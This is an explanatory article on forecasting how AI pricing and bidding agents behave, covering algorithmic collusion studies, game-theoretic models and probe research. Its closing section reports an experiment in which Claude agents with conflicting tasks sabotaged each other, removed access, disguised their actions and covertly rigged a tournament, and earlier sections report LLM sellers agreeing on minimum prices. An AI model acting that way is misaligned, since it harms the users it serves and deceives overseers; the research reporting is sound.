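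Play usually settled when the players' gains and losses nearly cancelled and their memories were short. When memories were long and payoffs were unrelated, strategies cycled or became chaotic. The chaos could involve so many dimensions that play was effectively random, and payoffs went through quiet periods interrupted by bursts of change. Galla and Farmer argue that a careful opponent could exploit a simple cycle but would never collect enough data to predict this kind of chaos. They also conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any algorithm.

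Even simple games can produce chaos. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports it with only two moves per player, though the chaos is low-dimensional, which leaves more room for prediction. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extends the random games to many players and finds that complex dynamics become "ubiquitous".

Unlike randomly drawn games, real markets have payoffs with a structure that may help learning, as in the shared-capacity game, where taking turns is enough. The results on chaos are still a reason to check an equilibrium forecast with repeated simulations, as for a mean-field path. If the runs diverge, a forecaster may still be able to predict the average price and the range of prices, but not next week's price.

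### Q-learning sellers and the forced price cut

Pricing is the most thoroughly studied case. In the standard *Bertrand* model, sellers set prices and customers respond. The one-round equilibrium price is about equal to cost if the goods are identical and sellers have equal costs, but higher if the goods differ somewhat, because a seller doesn't lose every customer to a slightly cheaper rival. In both cases, sellers would earn more if they all charged more.

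Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested in 2020 whether Q-learning programs would find these higher prices by themselves. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, describe the market, which they reuse. Two sellers have a cost of 1 per unit. Seller $i$'s share of customers is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1},$$

where the 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy nothing. The one-round equilibrium price works out at 1.47, with a profit of 0.22 for each seller. Joint profit is highest at a price of 1.92, where each earns 0.34. A seller who then cuts its price to 1.66 for one period earns 0.41, so high prices are tempting to undercut.

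Calvano's programs ended up with prices above 1.47, but this may have been only because they had failed to discover that undercutting was profitable. To check, the researchers waited until learning had finished and forced one program to cut its price for one period. The other cut its own price in response, and the two then gradually returned to the old level. Fish and colleagues summarise the learned behaviour as resembling a reward-punishment scheme, with punishments that fade over several periods. The test also shows forecasters how a rival will respond to a price cut that nobody has yet made, which they can't learn from ordinary price records.

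One objection, made in *Artificial Collusion* (*Management Science*), is that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to a firm. In the experiments, competitors also had to start the same algorithm at the same time with the same settings, and keep using it even though the first alternative pricing rule outperformed it. The paper suggests that companies would need an explicit agreement to synchronise like this.

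Another explanation is weak exploration. A program that stops experimenting too early may settle on a high price because it hasn't tried a lower one often enough under the right conditions. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that this can make prices look collusive without any sophisticated strategy. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites their work among several studies in which small changes to the exploration rule changed the outcome.

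If punishment keeps prices high, a new competitor that undercuts them will start a price war. If high prices result from poor exploration, the newcomer can take customers without starting one, at least until the other program learns more. The response to the forced price cut is evidence of punishment in Calvano's pairs, but it doesn't show that other algorithms would behave the same way. Luo and colleagues found no credible threats among their jointly trained pairs.

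Bichler and colleagues show that prices can depend heavily on which algorithms the sellers use. They paired seven standard learning algorithms in every combination, including each with itself, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every sale. After ten million periods, prices were competitive in 20 of the 21 pairings without one of the algorithms, UCB, and in 5 of the 7 with it. Two copies of UCB kept the price 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling. A likely reason is that UCB doesn't choose its prices at random, so two copies can raise and lower their prices together and never learn what undercutting earns. Collina and colleagues list this kind of coupling among the known explanations for high algorithmic prices.

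Even algorithms that do become competitive can take a long time to get there. When both algorithms in a pair calculated what every possible price would have earned, they settled within 10,000 periods. When neither did, the median was 600,000 periods, which is more than a year if prices change every minute and 68 years if they change every hour. The market won't finish this learning phase within most companies' planning horizons, so a forecast has to describe how the algorithms behave while they are still learning.

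### Language-model sellers

Language models don't need this training, so the objection about time doesn't apply to them. Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents the market described above. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for up to 100 past periods, along with notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention cooperation or say that the other seller was a computer.

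The researchers did 21 runs of 300 periods with each of two prompts. The first prompt repeated that the agent shouldn't undermine profitability. The second encouraged exploration and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the one-round equilibrium, but the first led to much higher prices, with profits close to the joint maximum. The link between lower prices and higher sales wasn't new information to the GPT-4 agents, as the researchers confirmed by asking them, so the prompt's emphasis seems to have mattered more than the information in it.

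The researchers tested whether fear of a price war helped raise prices by resetting the simulations to early periods and replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that such notes can raise prices, but weaker evidence that they usually do, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' original plans mentioned a price war. In the ordinary runs, agents also tended to follow a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several periods. This resembles the response to Calvano's forced cut, although here the researchers inferred the pattern from prices the agents chose themselves.

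The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results hold with GPT-5.2 as well as the older GPT-4. It also reports similar results in first-price auctions, where the equivalent of a high price is a low bid. The auction results make it more plausible that the restrained bids in the shared-capacity logs were learned.

Keppo and colleagues used the open model DeepSeek-R1 to test what happens when the sellers differ. They set an agent's patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit, and limited its data by hiding competitors' past prices.

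| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner still learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner with learning switched off | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
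| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and data reduced the price rise, but a difference in model size didn't. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The 8% rise with an active Q-learner is no lower than the 7% with unequal data, which the paper classifies as medium collusion, yet the paper concludes that pairing different algorithms breaks up collusion completely. The percentages for different numbers of sellers are hard to compare, because the competitive price falls when sellers join. In Fish and colleagues' market, the price that maximises joint profit is 31% above the competitive price with two sellers and 46% above it with three. That may explain part of the jump from 22% to 36%, but it makes the drop to 3% with five sellers more striking.

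Anthropic's pricing experiment seems to contradict that drop. Three to eight profit-maximising agents with identical wholesale costs competed in a Bertrand game. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Without direct communication, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny, and Anthropic describes this as collusion too.

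The agreements on minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are more ambiguous, because competing sellers with identical costs would also end up at identical prices, close to cost. We need to know the price level to tell collusion from competition, and Anthropic doesn't report it. It also doesn't report the number of runs or whether the result was the same with three sellers as with eight. Keppo's five sellers couldn't message each other, so the two experiments may not conflict.

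The way a company connects the model to the market can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues compared agents that choose one price every period from the raw price history with agents that receive a summary and choose a set of probabilities to use for the next 25 periods. Two agents of the first kind kept prices high even when the cheapest seller took the whole market, while two of the second kind moved towards the competitive price. The two kinds differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't identify which difference was responsible. But it means that an auditor who knows a seller's model and prompt, but not how the model is connected to the market, may still predict the wrong price.

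Against the standard algorithms, language-model agents earned more by undercutting them during the algorithms' long learning phase. Most of this advantage disappeared against algorithms that could calculate the profit from every possible price. Against a simple rule that always undercuts, the agents raised their own price and accepted being slightly undercut. Some mixed pairs never settled. One agent repeatedly returned to the highest price, its rival learned to stay a little below, and the higher-priced agent occasionally dropped its price to win customers. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost throughout. A forecast of one stable price would miss these changes, even if it got the average price right.

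### Markets with human sellers

Collina and colleagues study what happens if one seller in a market of AI agents goes back to setting prices by hand. They prove a theorem and run no experiment with people. For the proof, they assume that the AI agents' strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game and that the human is a no-regret learner.

The core of the argument is short. Suppose the human earns an average of $c$ per round, with costs of zero and a maximum price of 1. The human could have charged any fixed price $p$ and sold whenever all the others charged more. Having no regret means that $p$ times the share of such rounds is at most $c$, so the rivals' lowest price exceeds $p$ in at most a share $c/p$ of rounds. Its average is therefore at most

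$$\int_0^1\min\left(1,\frac cp\right)dp=c\left(1+\ln\frac1c\right).$$

In a market with $N$ sellers, the least profitable one earns at most $1/N$ in equilibrium. It can't earn more by switching to manual pricing, because the original strategies were an equilibrium. Setting $c=1/N$ therefore gives a maximum average price of $(1+\ln N)/N$ after it switches. A price of 1 would fall to at most 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred, but could still be 0.85 with two. Collina and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for any seller whose profit is at or below the median. If the most profitable seller switches, the price can stay close to 1.

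If several sellers switch, the limit is the $M/e^{M-1}$ given earlier, whatever the AI agents do. But with a single human, the AI agents can keep the price near 1 if they know about the switch and form a new equilibrium around it. Language-model agents that read the price history might notice the switch, so the more reassuring version of the theorem may not apply to them. Collina and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments with people. Two found that prices rose as more sellers used algorithms, while another found that prices in mixed markets could fall below those in all-human markets.

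### German petrol stations

All the evidence so far comes from simulations, laboratories or proofs. The best market evidence is older and concerns a different technology. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations around 2017, when pricing software became widely available. Germany publishes station prices, so the software could track competitors' prices closely.

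Nobody published which stations used it, so the researchers inferred adoption from behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a separate summary in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, most of them in mid-2017.

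Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect margins. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that its headquarters supported the software, then estimated the effect of adoption that resulted from this support. Clark and Ershov give an average margin increase of roughly 15%. The method would still give a wrong estimate if a brand changed its pricing in other ways at the same time.

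The local pattern is more informative than the average. Assad and colleagues found that margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, so a single adopter in a two-station market made no measurable difference. Clark and Ershov report increases of almost 40% in markets where every station had adopted, compared with markets where none had. If the software only helped a station estimate demand, we would expect it to help a monopolist or a lone adopter too.

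Where all stations had adopted pricing algorithms, a station became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to an increase. This pattern is consistent with stations punishing competitors for undercutting them. The method may have produced part of the result, because it used changes in response speed as one sign that a station had adopted an algorithm, but that wouldn't explain why only the response to cuts changed.

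The data don't show which software each station used. Two stations with the same supplier might coordinate through shared data or identical rules, without either program learning how the other reacts. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities collect this information because the right policy depends on it. Forecasters need it too, because a new competitor with different software might break coordination based on shared data or identical rules, but provoke retaliation from programs that have learned to react to each other.

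There is no comparable study of language-model sellers. Keppo and colleagues say that companies started using them too recently to have produced much public data. Fish and colleagues cite work by Adams and others (2026) finding that markups grew faster at companies that adopted AI pricing of any kind, but that comparison alone doesn't show whether the companies' algorithms were reacting to each other.

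## How language-model agents play against one another

An equilibrium forecast for language-model agents assumes that each agent maximises the payoff in its instructions, has correct beliefs about the others, and makes the best reply to those beliefs. The pricing experiments cast doubt on these assumptions, since GPT-4 sellers with the same goal set quite different prices under two similar prompts. A forecaster needs to know which assumption failed, because an agent that gives weight to its rivals' profits may keep its bids low for years, whereas one that bids low because it chooses badly may stop with the next model release.

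### Limited anticipation and imperfect choice

Economists have two standard alternatives to perfect best responses, both developed to explain experiments with people. *Level-k* reasoning limits how many steps ahead a player thinks. A level-0 player doesn't reason strategically, a level-1 player makes the best response to level 0, and in general

$$a_k=BR(a_{k-1}).$$

The usual test is the *beauty contest*, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players pick 50 on average, level-1 players pick 33.3, level-2 players pick 22.2 and level-3 players pick 14.8. Only endless reasoning leads to the Nash equilibrium of zero. In a 1995 experiment, people picked about 36.7 on average, so the winning target was about 24.5, and a player who picked zero would have done worse than one who stopped at level 2.

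*Quantal response* assumes that players choose better actions more often, but not always. In its most common form, the probability of action $a$ is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\lambda u(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\lambda u(a')}},$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected payoff given what the others do. At $\lambda=0$ the player chooses at random, and as $\lambda$ grows it almost always picks the best action. If everyone chooses this way and expects the others to do so too, the result is a quantal response equilibrium.

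Suppose the two agents in the shared-capacity game can bid only 0.1 or 0.5. Bidding 0.5 earns 0.267 more than bidding 0.1, whichever bid the other agent makes. With $\lambda=5$, each agent therefore bids 0.5 in 79% of rounds, and the average price is 0.83. With $\lambda=10$, each bids 0.5 in 94% of rounds, and the average price is 0.95, compared with a Nash price of 1.00.

Neither quantal response nor level-k reasoning explains two agents that both keep bidding 0.1. In a single round, quantal response predicts that the higher bid is at least as likely as the lower one, and level-k reasoning predicts 0.1 only if the agents don't reason at all. Agents that keep their bids this low must be thinking about later rounds or pursuing something besides their own payoff.

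### Gemini agents in the shared-capacity game

Yao and colleagues tested agents in this game, with the same value of 2 for a full unit. They also used a Cournot game, in which each firm chooses a quantity $x_i$ and earns $x_i(b_i-X)$, where $X$ is the total quantity. The agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro in separate sessions, so none could see another's reasoning. Every prompt included the payoff formula and an instruction to think before acting.

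When told to maximise only their current-round payoff, the agents made best responses and converged to the Nash equilibrium, apart from small random deviations. The model can therefore calculate best responses, so departures from equilibrium under other prompts are unlikely to be arithmetic errors.

Agents told to maximise their total payoff over many rounds changed their actions very slowly, and their later actions depended on their random first move. The behaviour of such agents can probably be predicted better from the opening rounds of a log than from the equilibrium.

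With a third prompt, agents in a ten-round bidding game were told that if they all lower their bids by the same factor, they keep their shares and pay less. Over three successive trials, a pair of agents moved towards and eventually reached the highest possible joint payoff. In one round, agent 1 bid 0.1 and agent 2 bid 0.2. Agent 1 earned 0.57, up from 0.50 at the equilibrium. In its written reasoning, it decided to keep bidding 0.1, expecting agent 2 to lower its bid and both to earn 0.90.

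Besides hinting at mutual gain, the third prompt advised agents to signal cooperation with a bid well below the Nash level, match low bids and punish high ones. The result shows that Gemini can carry out a cooperative strategy described to it, but it's weak evidence that Gemini would find one unaided. Yao and colleagues' general claim that agents "tend to cooperate" over multiple rounds therefore seems too broad. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 sellers are better evidence for that claim, because they kept prices high even though their prompts didn't mention cooperation.

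Larger groups also cooperated when agents could see each agent's action. When agents saw only the total, they behaved erratically and didn't approach the joint optimum, even though an agent needs only the total to work out its own payoff. Yao and colleagues conclude that the agents have a notion of fairness, which requires comparing individuals. Another possible explanation is that an agent can't follow advice to match or punish an opponent if it can't tell who bid what. Under either explanation, agents would find it harder to cooperate on low bids if a cloud provider published only the price than if it published every bid.

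### A payoff that includes the other agents

To describe this behaviour, Yao and colleagues replace each agent's payoff $u_i$ with

$$W_i=u_i+\theta_i\sum_{j\ne i}\hat u_{ij}-\frac{\kappa_i}{2}\sum_{j\ne i}(x_i-x_j)^2 .$$

The second term weights agent $i$'s estimate of the others' payoffs by $\theta_i$. The third penalises the agent for acting differently from them, with weight $\kappa_i$. When $\kappa_i=0$, the agent maximises its own payoff if $\theta_i=0$ and the group's total payoff if $\theta_i=1$.

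When two agents make the same bid in the shared-capacity game, the third term is zero and the best bid is $x=(1-\theta)/2$. A bid of 0.5 corresponds to $\theta=0$, and the logged bids of 0.1 to $\theta=0.8$. In the Cournot game with $b=15$, the same calculation gives $x=15/(3+\theta)$, so the Nash quantity is 5 (at $\theta=0$) and the joint optimum is 3.75 (at $\theta=1$). Each firm's profit is 25 at the Nash quantity and 28.1 at the joint optimum. In one run, both Gemini agents started at 5. One cut its quantity to 4, the other followed two rounds later, and both reached 3.75 by round five.

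The formula fits these actions, but some pair of weights would fit any action, because each action gives only one equation for two unknown weights. In one test, the researchers made the opponent break the cooperation by producing 5.625, and agent 1 produced 5. They set $\theta=0$ and obtained $\kappa=1$, which they interpret as punishment through the similarity term. Setting $\kappa=0$ instead gives $\theta=-0.11$, a slight willingness to harm the opponent, which explains the action equally well. Agent 1 may also have gone back to 5 because it is the Nash quantity.

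The paper also proposes rules for how the weights change, which it derived from the agents' reasoning and actions in the same experiments. When all actions are visible, the rule for $\theta$ is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{T-t}{T}\,e^{-cE_t},$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds, $E_t$ is how far the opponent exceeded the cooperative quantity, and $c$ is a constant. In a ten-round game, this allows $\theta$ to be at most 0.6 in round five and 0.2 in round nine. The paper's own estimates for those rounds are 1.0 and 0.6. The rule gets the direction right near the end, when the agents did drop their cooperation and finally played a best response, but it doesn't reproduce the size of the weights.

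A fair test is to estimate $\theta$ in one game and use it to predict behaviour in another. Bids of 0.1 imply $\theta=0.8$, which predicts a Cournot quantity of 3.95, close to the observed 3.75. This test is easy to pass because every $\theta$ between 0.5 and 1 predicts a quantity between 3.75 and 4.29. Predicting bids from quantities is much harder because a small error in the quantity can make the predicted bid badly wrong. A quantity of 3.95 implies a bid of 0.1, but a quantity of 3.75, only 5% lower, implies a bid of zero.

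The weights may not carry over even within one game. When the two agents' values differed enough, they abruptly stopped cooperating and essentially played best responses. For now, the formula summarises these experiments and is worth testing on others.

### Do language models play at a fixed level?

Teo (2026) argues in a working draft, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, that a language model associates each type of game with a certain depth of reasoning and keeps to it whatever happens during play. Teo tested Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with and without instruction training. Combining these with five temperatures, two levels of numerical precision and three ways of framing the game gave 360 settings.

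In the beauty contest, guesses fell steadily with model size across only four of the six sizes. Teo interprets the decline as a sign that larger models use more steps of reasoning. But guesses from four sizes would fall in perfect order by chance one time in 24, and leaving out the two exceptions weakens the evidence further.

The 32-billion-parameter model, one of the exceptions, guessed 44.44 at every temperature. If the model started from a level 0 of 50, that guess is less than one step of reasoning. If it started from 100, the guess is two steps, because 44.44 is two thirds of two thirds of 100. The level an analyst assigns to a model therefore depends on where the analyst assumes its reasoning began.

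The second game was a *public goods game* for groups of four. In each of ten rounds, each player had 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. Every contributed token returned 0.4 to each of the four players, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6. People in the comparison data reduced their contributions by 0.91 tokens per round. The Qwen agents' contributions rose on average at every model size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round.

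Steady contributions don't prove that the agents ignore one another, because four identical agents that already match each other have little to adapt to. Teo takes the steadiness as evidence that the agents don't revise their beliefs. But when Teo told the agents what the others contributed on average, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more tokens for each extra token from the others, depending on the temperature, which is close to the 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave only 0.12 to 0.23 more.

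The evidence from the end of the game is stronger. The largest instruction-trained model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known one. But it still contributed its usual amount in the announced final round at all but one sampling temperature. It seems to have responded to the type of game without working out what a last round implies.

That conclusion probably doesn't extend to more capable models. Yao and colleagues' Gemini agents did play a best response in the last round, and Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which models also defected at the end of a finite game. Teo also cites a study by Alekseenko and others, which found that frontier models guess around 18 in beauty contests, between levels 2 and 3.

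### From observations to beliefs to actions

Behaviour alone can't show whether an agent misjudged its opponent or judged correctly and then chose badly. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to separate the two in three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B). They used *linear probes*, simple statistical models trained to predict a hidden fact about the game from a language model's internal activity just before it acts. The researchers call the information a probe recovers an internal belief. They also asked the models about the hidden facts directly.

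The models played three kinds of game. In the first, a model repeatedly chose A or B against an opponent that chose between them with fixed, hidden probabilities. The second was a three-player poker game with a 20-card deck, in which an opponent's card was hidden. The third was The Chameleon, a word game in which one of four players doesn't know the secret word and tries to avoid discovery.

The probes beat the models' stated beliefs in four of five comparisons, so an agent may have worked out more about a rival than it says when asked what it expects the rival to do. But the internal beliefs had weaknesses. In one test, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the model had to work out which one it was facing. For the larger models, the probes were right more than 75% of the time when each type had a single strategy, but less than 65% of the time when each type's strategy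 changed with the kind of round.

Beliefs also became less responsive to evidence over time. The researchers measured how closely each change in belief correlated with the change required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the two-action games and by the third turn in the other two games. The changes also became smaller than the rule required. An agent like this would probably be slow to notice that a long-standing rival had changed its policy, although the opponents in the two-action games never changed theirs.

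The models were worse at using their beliefs. Across 1,000 two-action games, the best response to a model's own internal belief would have earned more than the model's actual play in about 95% of games. This percentage doesn't show how large the losses were, because any randomness in a model's choices reduces its earnings. On average, Llama's play achieved only 34.4% of the possible gain over random choice, and acting on its internal beliefs would have raised this to about 97%. Replacing each model's choice probabilities with its most likely action didn't change the conclusion.

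The researchers also altered a model's internal activity directly to shift its belief about the opponent. In the two-action games, this moved the model's choices towards those it would make against the kind of opponent it now believed it faced in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The beliefs therefore influenced the choices only weakly.

The problem came partly from the models' preference for the letter A. When A was the better action, they often chose it with probability above 0.9, but they chose B much less reliably when B was better. When the researchers changed the labels, the models still favoured whichever action was labelled A. Quantal response can't predict this kind of error, because it makes two actions with the same expected payoff equally likely. Writing the model's internal belief into the prompt reduced the bias but didn't consistently raise payoffs.

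These agents had to answer immediately, without written reasoning, which may explain why they were so much worse than the Gemini agents at finding best responses. A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, largely closed the gap between belief and action in two-action games, but the gap reappeared with three actions. An operator can easily check its own agent by swapping the action labels and seeing whether the choices change.

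### A proof that agents eventually reach equilibrium

Against this evidence of poor play stands a theorem. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that agents can approach a Nash equilibrium without always making the best response. Kang's agents work as follows:

1. An agent starts with a finite list of strategies that its opponents might be following, and a probability for each.
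2. After every round, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule. If strategy $g$ predicted the opponents' latest action $a_t$ with probability $g(a_t\mid h_t)$ after history $h_t$, then
$$p_{t+1}(g)\propto p_t(g)\,g(a_t\mid h_t).$$
3. It draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities, and plans the best response to it for the rest of the game.

Acting on a single guess lowers an agent's payoff at first. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss compared with using all the probabilities is at most $1-\sum_g p_t(g)^2$, where $p_t(g)$ is the probability the agent gives strategy $g$ at time $t$. This limit is 0.42 if the agent gives two strategies probabilities of 70% and 30%, and 0.02 if it gives them 99% and 1%. As evidence accumulates, the agent predicts its opponents accurately and responds nearly optimally to those predictions. If all agents do this,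 their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game, although they may stay wrong about what would happen in situations that don't arise.

The theorem assumes that the game goes on indefinitely, that every agent sees every action, and that the opponents' true strategies are on the agent's list. It also assumes that any other strategies on the list that would lead to a different plan eventually lose their probability. Kang excludes a class of games that includes rock-paper-scissors, so the theorem doesn't conflict with Foster and Young's result, which concerns games like matching pennies. An extension allows agents to learn their own payoffs from noisy private results.

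The assumption that the list covers a competitor's strategy is the hardest to meet in deployed systems. A listed strategy can include learning if its learning rule is fixed from the start, but the competitor's operator may rewrite a prompt or install a new model in a way that nobody listed. The assumption about updating is also doubtful, because Sobotka and colleagues found that belief changes weakened within ten rounds.

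Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium the agents will reach or when, so it doesn't narrow the range of possible prices in the repeated bidding game.

Kang tested the idea with pairs of copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about alternating price promotions. Each method was run 20 times per game. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of continuing after each further round. In one method, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In another, it predicted the opponent's next action and then replied. In the full method, it named the opponent's likely strategy from a list, and the surrounding software then simulated possible replies and picked the best. The table shows how often play matched each target in rounds 190 to 200, as a range across the five games.

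| Target | Direct choice | Predict and reply | Infer and plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action | 0–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Specified cooperative pattern | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium action, payoffs unknown | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Specified cooperative pattern, payoffs unknown | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

The first target is easy to meet. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual defection and mutual cooperation meet it, and agents that chose directly missed it in only one game. The cooperative pattern is much harder to follow, and only the planning agents did so reliably.

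For the cooperative tests, however, Kang described the pattern in every agent's prompt and asked the agent to expect its opponent to follow it. The opponent was a copy with the same prompt. The experiment shows that an agent with planning software can maintain an equilibrium that someone has chosen for it, but not that agents from competing companies would find one.

The other two methods had the same description but almost never followed the pattern, whereas the Gemini agents cooperated with a description and no planning software. The models, games and amount of written reasoning all differed, so either result alone would be a poor guide to how a third agent would behave.

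### What a forecast has to specify

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a *harness*, the code that writes its prompts, keeps its state and calls its tools. Changing only the harness took Kang's cooperative results from 0% to nearly 100%, so knowing that a competitor uses Qwen 3.5 isn't enough to predict its behaviour.

A description of the model's version has to include its numerical precision. Operators often store a model's parameters with fewer bits to save money, and in the beauty contest, going from eight bits to four changed the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's guess from about 44.5 to 0.9. Teo found no systematic effect of precision in the public goods game, so this may be a rare accident, but a forecaster wouldn't know without testing the version in use. The models in these studies are also smaller or older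 than today's strongest ones. Andon Labs' vending results cover recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5, but a forecaster can't tell from earnings alone whether a model had a wrong belief about the other agents or responded badly to a correct one.

A forecast also depends on the exact prompt, including the objective, any strategic advice, the form of the answer and whether the number of rounds is stated. When Yao and colleagues didn't state it, their agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, and the results varied strongly between models. A test over ten announced rounds is therefore a poor predictor of behaviour in an open-ended market.

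The forecaster also needs to specify what the agent remembers. Sobotka and colleagues tried to recover the opponent's past actions from Llama's internal activity after 15 rounds. The first and latest actions were easiest to recover, and those in the middle were hardest. If a harness shortens or summarises the history, the agent may respond to different events than it did in the test.

Finally, the forecaster needs to state whether the agent sees what each counterpart bids, whether it knows their values, and what its prompt leads it to expect from them.

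Agent 1's operator in the shared-capacity game knows none of this about agent 2, but can still run plausible versions of agent 2. Suppose agent 1 raises its bid from 0.1 to 0.347. A version that maximises each round's payoff responds by bidding 0.486. A version with Yao and colleagues' cooperative prompt also bids high, to punish agent 1.

If agent 1 then returns to 0.1, the first version replies with 0.347, which leaves agent 1 with 0.35. The second version may also return to 0.1, restoring agent 1's original 0.90. In the Cournot test, a Gemini agent did go back to the cooperative quantity after its opponent cut production. Agent 1's operator would therefore want to know, before raising the agent's bid, whether lowering it again would restore the original outcome.

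## When players, actions and goals are not fixed in advance

The two versions of agent 2 in that example can only bid. A language-model agent with general tools, such as email, a web browser and a command line, has other ways to get computing power. It could offer agent 1 a deal, ask the provider for a discount, rent capacity elsewhere or interfere with agent 1's requests. To use any of the models so far, the analyst must list the players, their actions and their payoffs in advance. With agents like these, the analyst may leave out a player who matters, fail to think of an action, or assume a goal that the agent later gives up.

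### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which all of these problems appeared. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model worked on the same program, on a machine that all three could change. One copy was told to rewrite the program in the language Rust, another in Go and the third in TypeScript, so they couldn't all succeed. Nobody told them about one another. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

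All the models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged the others' work while protecting their own, for example by stopping each other's programs, removing each other's access and disguising what they had done. An episode could end:

- in a truce, if all three agents agreed on a resolution
- by force, if one agent locked the others out
- by withdrawal, if all but one refused to continue
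- without any settlement.

Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, or all but two or three. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, which sells checks on agent-written code, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 episodes and 60% of Opus 4.6 episodes ended by force. Anthropic's text doesn't confirm these figures. If they are right, just under 50 episodes per model ended in withdrawal, a truce or no settlement. Anthropic does report that dozens never settled.

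Newer models coordinated better if judged only by how the conflicts ended, but the Mythos models often locked the other agents out before restoring their access and negotiating. Anthropic concludes that a model better at carrying out tasks isn't necessarily better at coordinating, and may use force sooner. The results seem to support the narrower claim that capability improved how the conflicts ended more reliably than how they began. The difference matters to a forecaster because the researchers count an episode as a truce even if one agent shut the others out along the way.

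*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers deliberately assigned the conflicting tasks and gave the agents full control of the machine, two conditions that rarely occur together in normal use. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often such conflicts happen.

### What a simple game would have missed

The agents didn't know at first that there were three players, and found out from the damage to their work. In many of the successful truces they also asked a human to intervene, which added another player. An analyst might have missed both the discovery and the human by modelling this as a game between three players who know about each other and can either continue their own migration or stop.

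The agents also had wrong beliefs about each other's motives. A Bayesian game allows for unknown motives, but only if each agent initially gives the true explanation some probability. An agent that considers sabotage the only possible explanation will take every change by another agent as evidence of it, and its retaliation gives the others evidence that it is a saboteur. In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions.

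In a separate experiment, Anthropic tested a related skill, working out whom to believe. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, which the agent could discover only by comparing the reports. When that scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models were therefore better at spotting an unreliable source, but the scripted scout couldn't adapt its lies as a real opponent could.

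The list of actions was incomplete too. Because the agents had full control of the shared machine, each could change what the others were able to do. A Markov game can represent this by making each agent's options depend on the state, but only if the analyst thinks of it beforehand. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents invented a tournament, which would have been harder to anticipate. They agreed to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. The Rust agent helped choose the measurements, and its written reasoning shows that it expected them to favour Rust and was careful not to make this obvious.

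The losers then handed the program to the Rust agent. Nothing in the setup forced them to, so a model in which each agent's only goal is to finish its own migration would predict that they start again. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* notes that the agreement left two of the three users without what they asked for. An analyst could therefore correctly predict a truce between the agents and still be wrong about the users' payoffs.

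### Failures in a two-week live test

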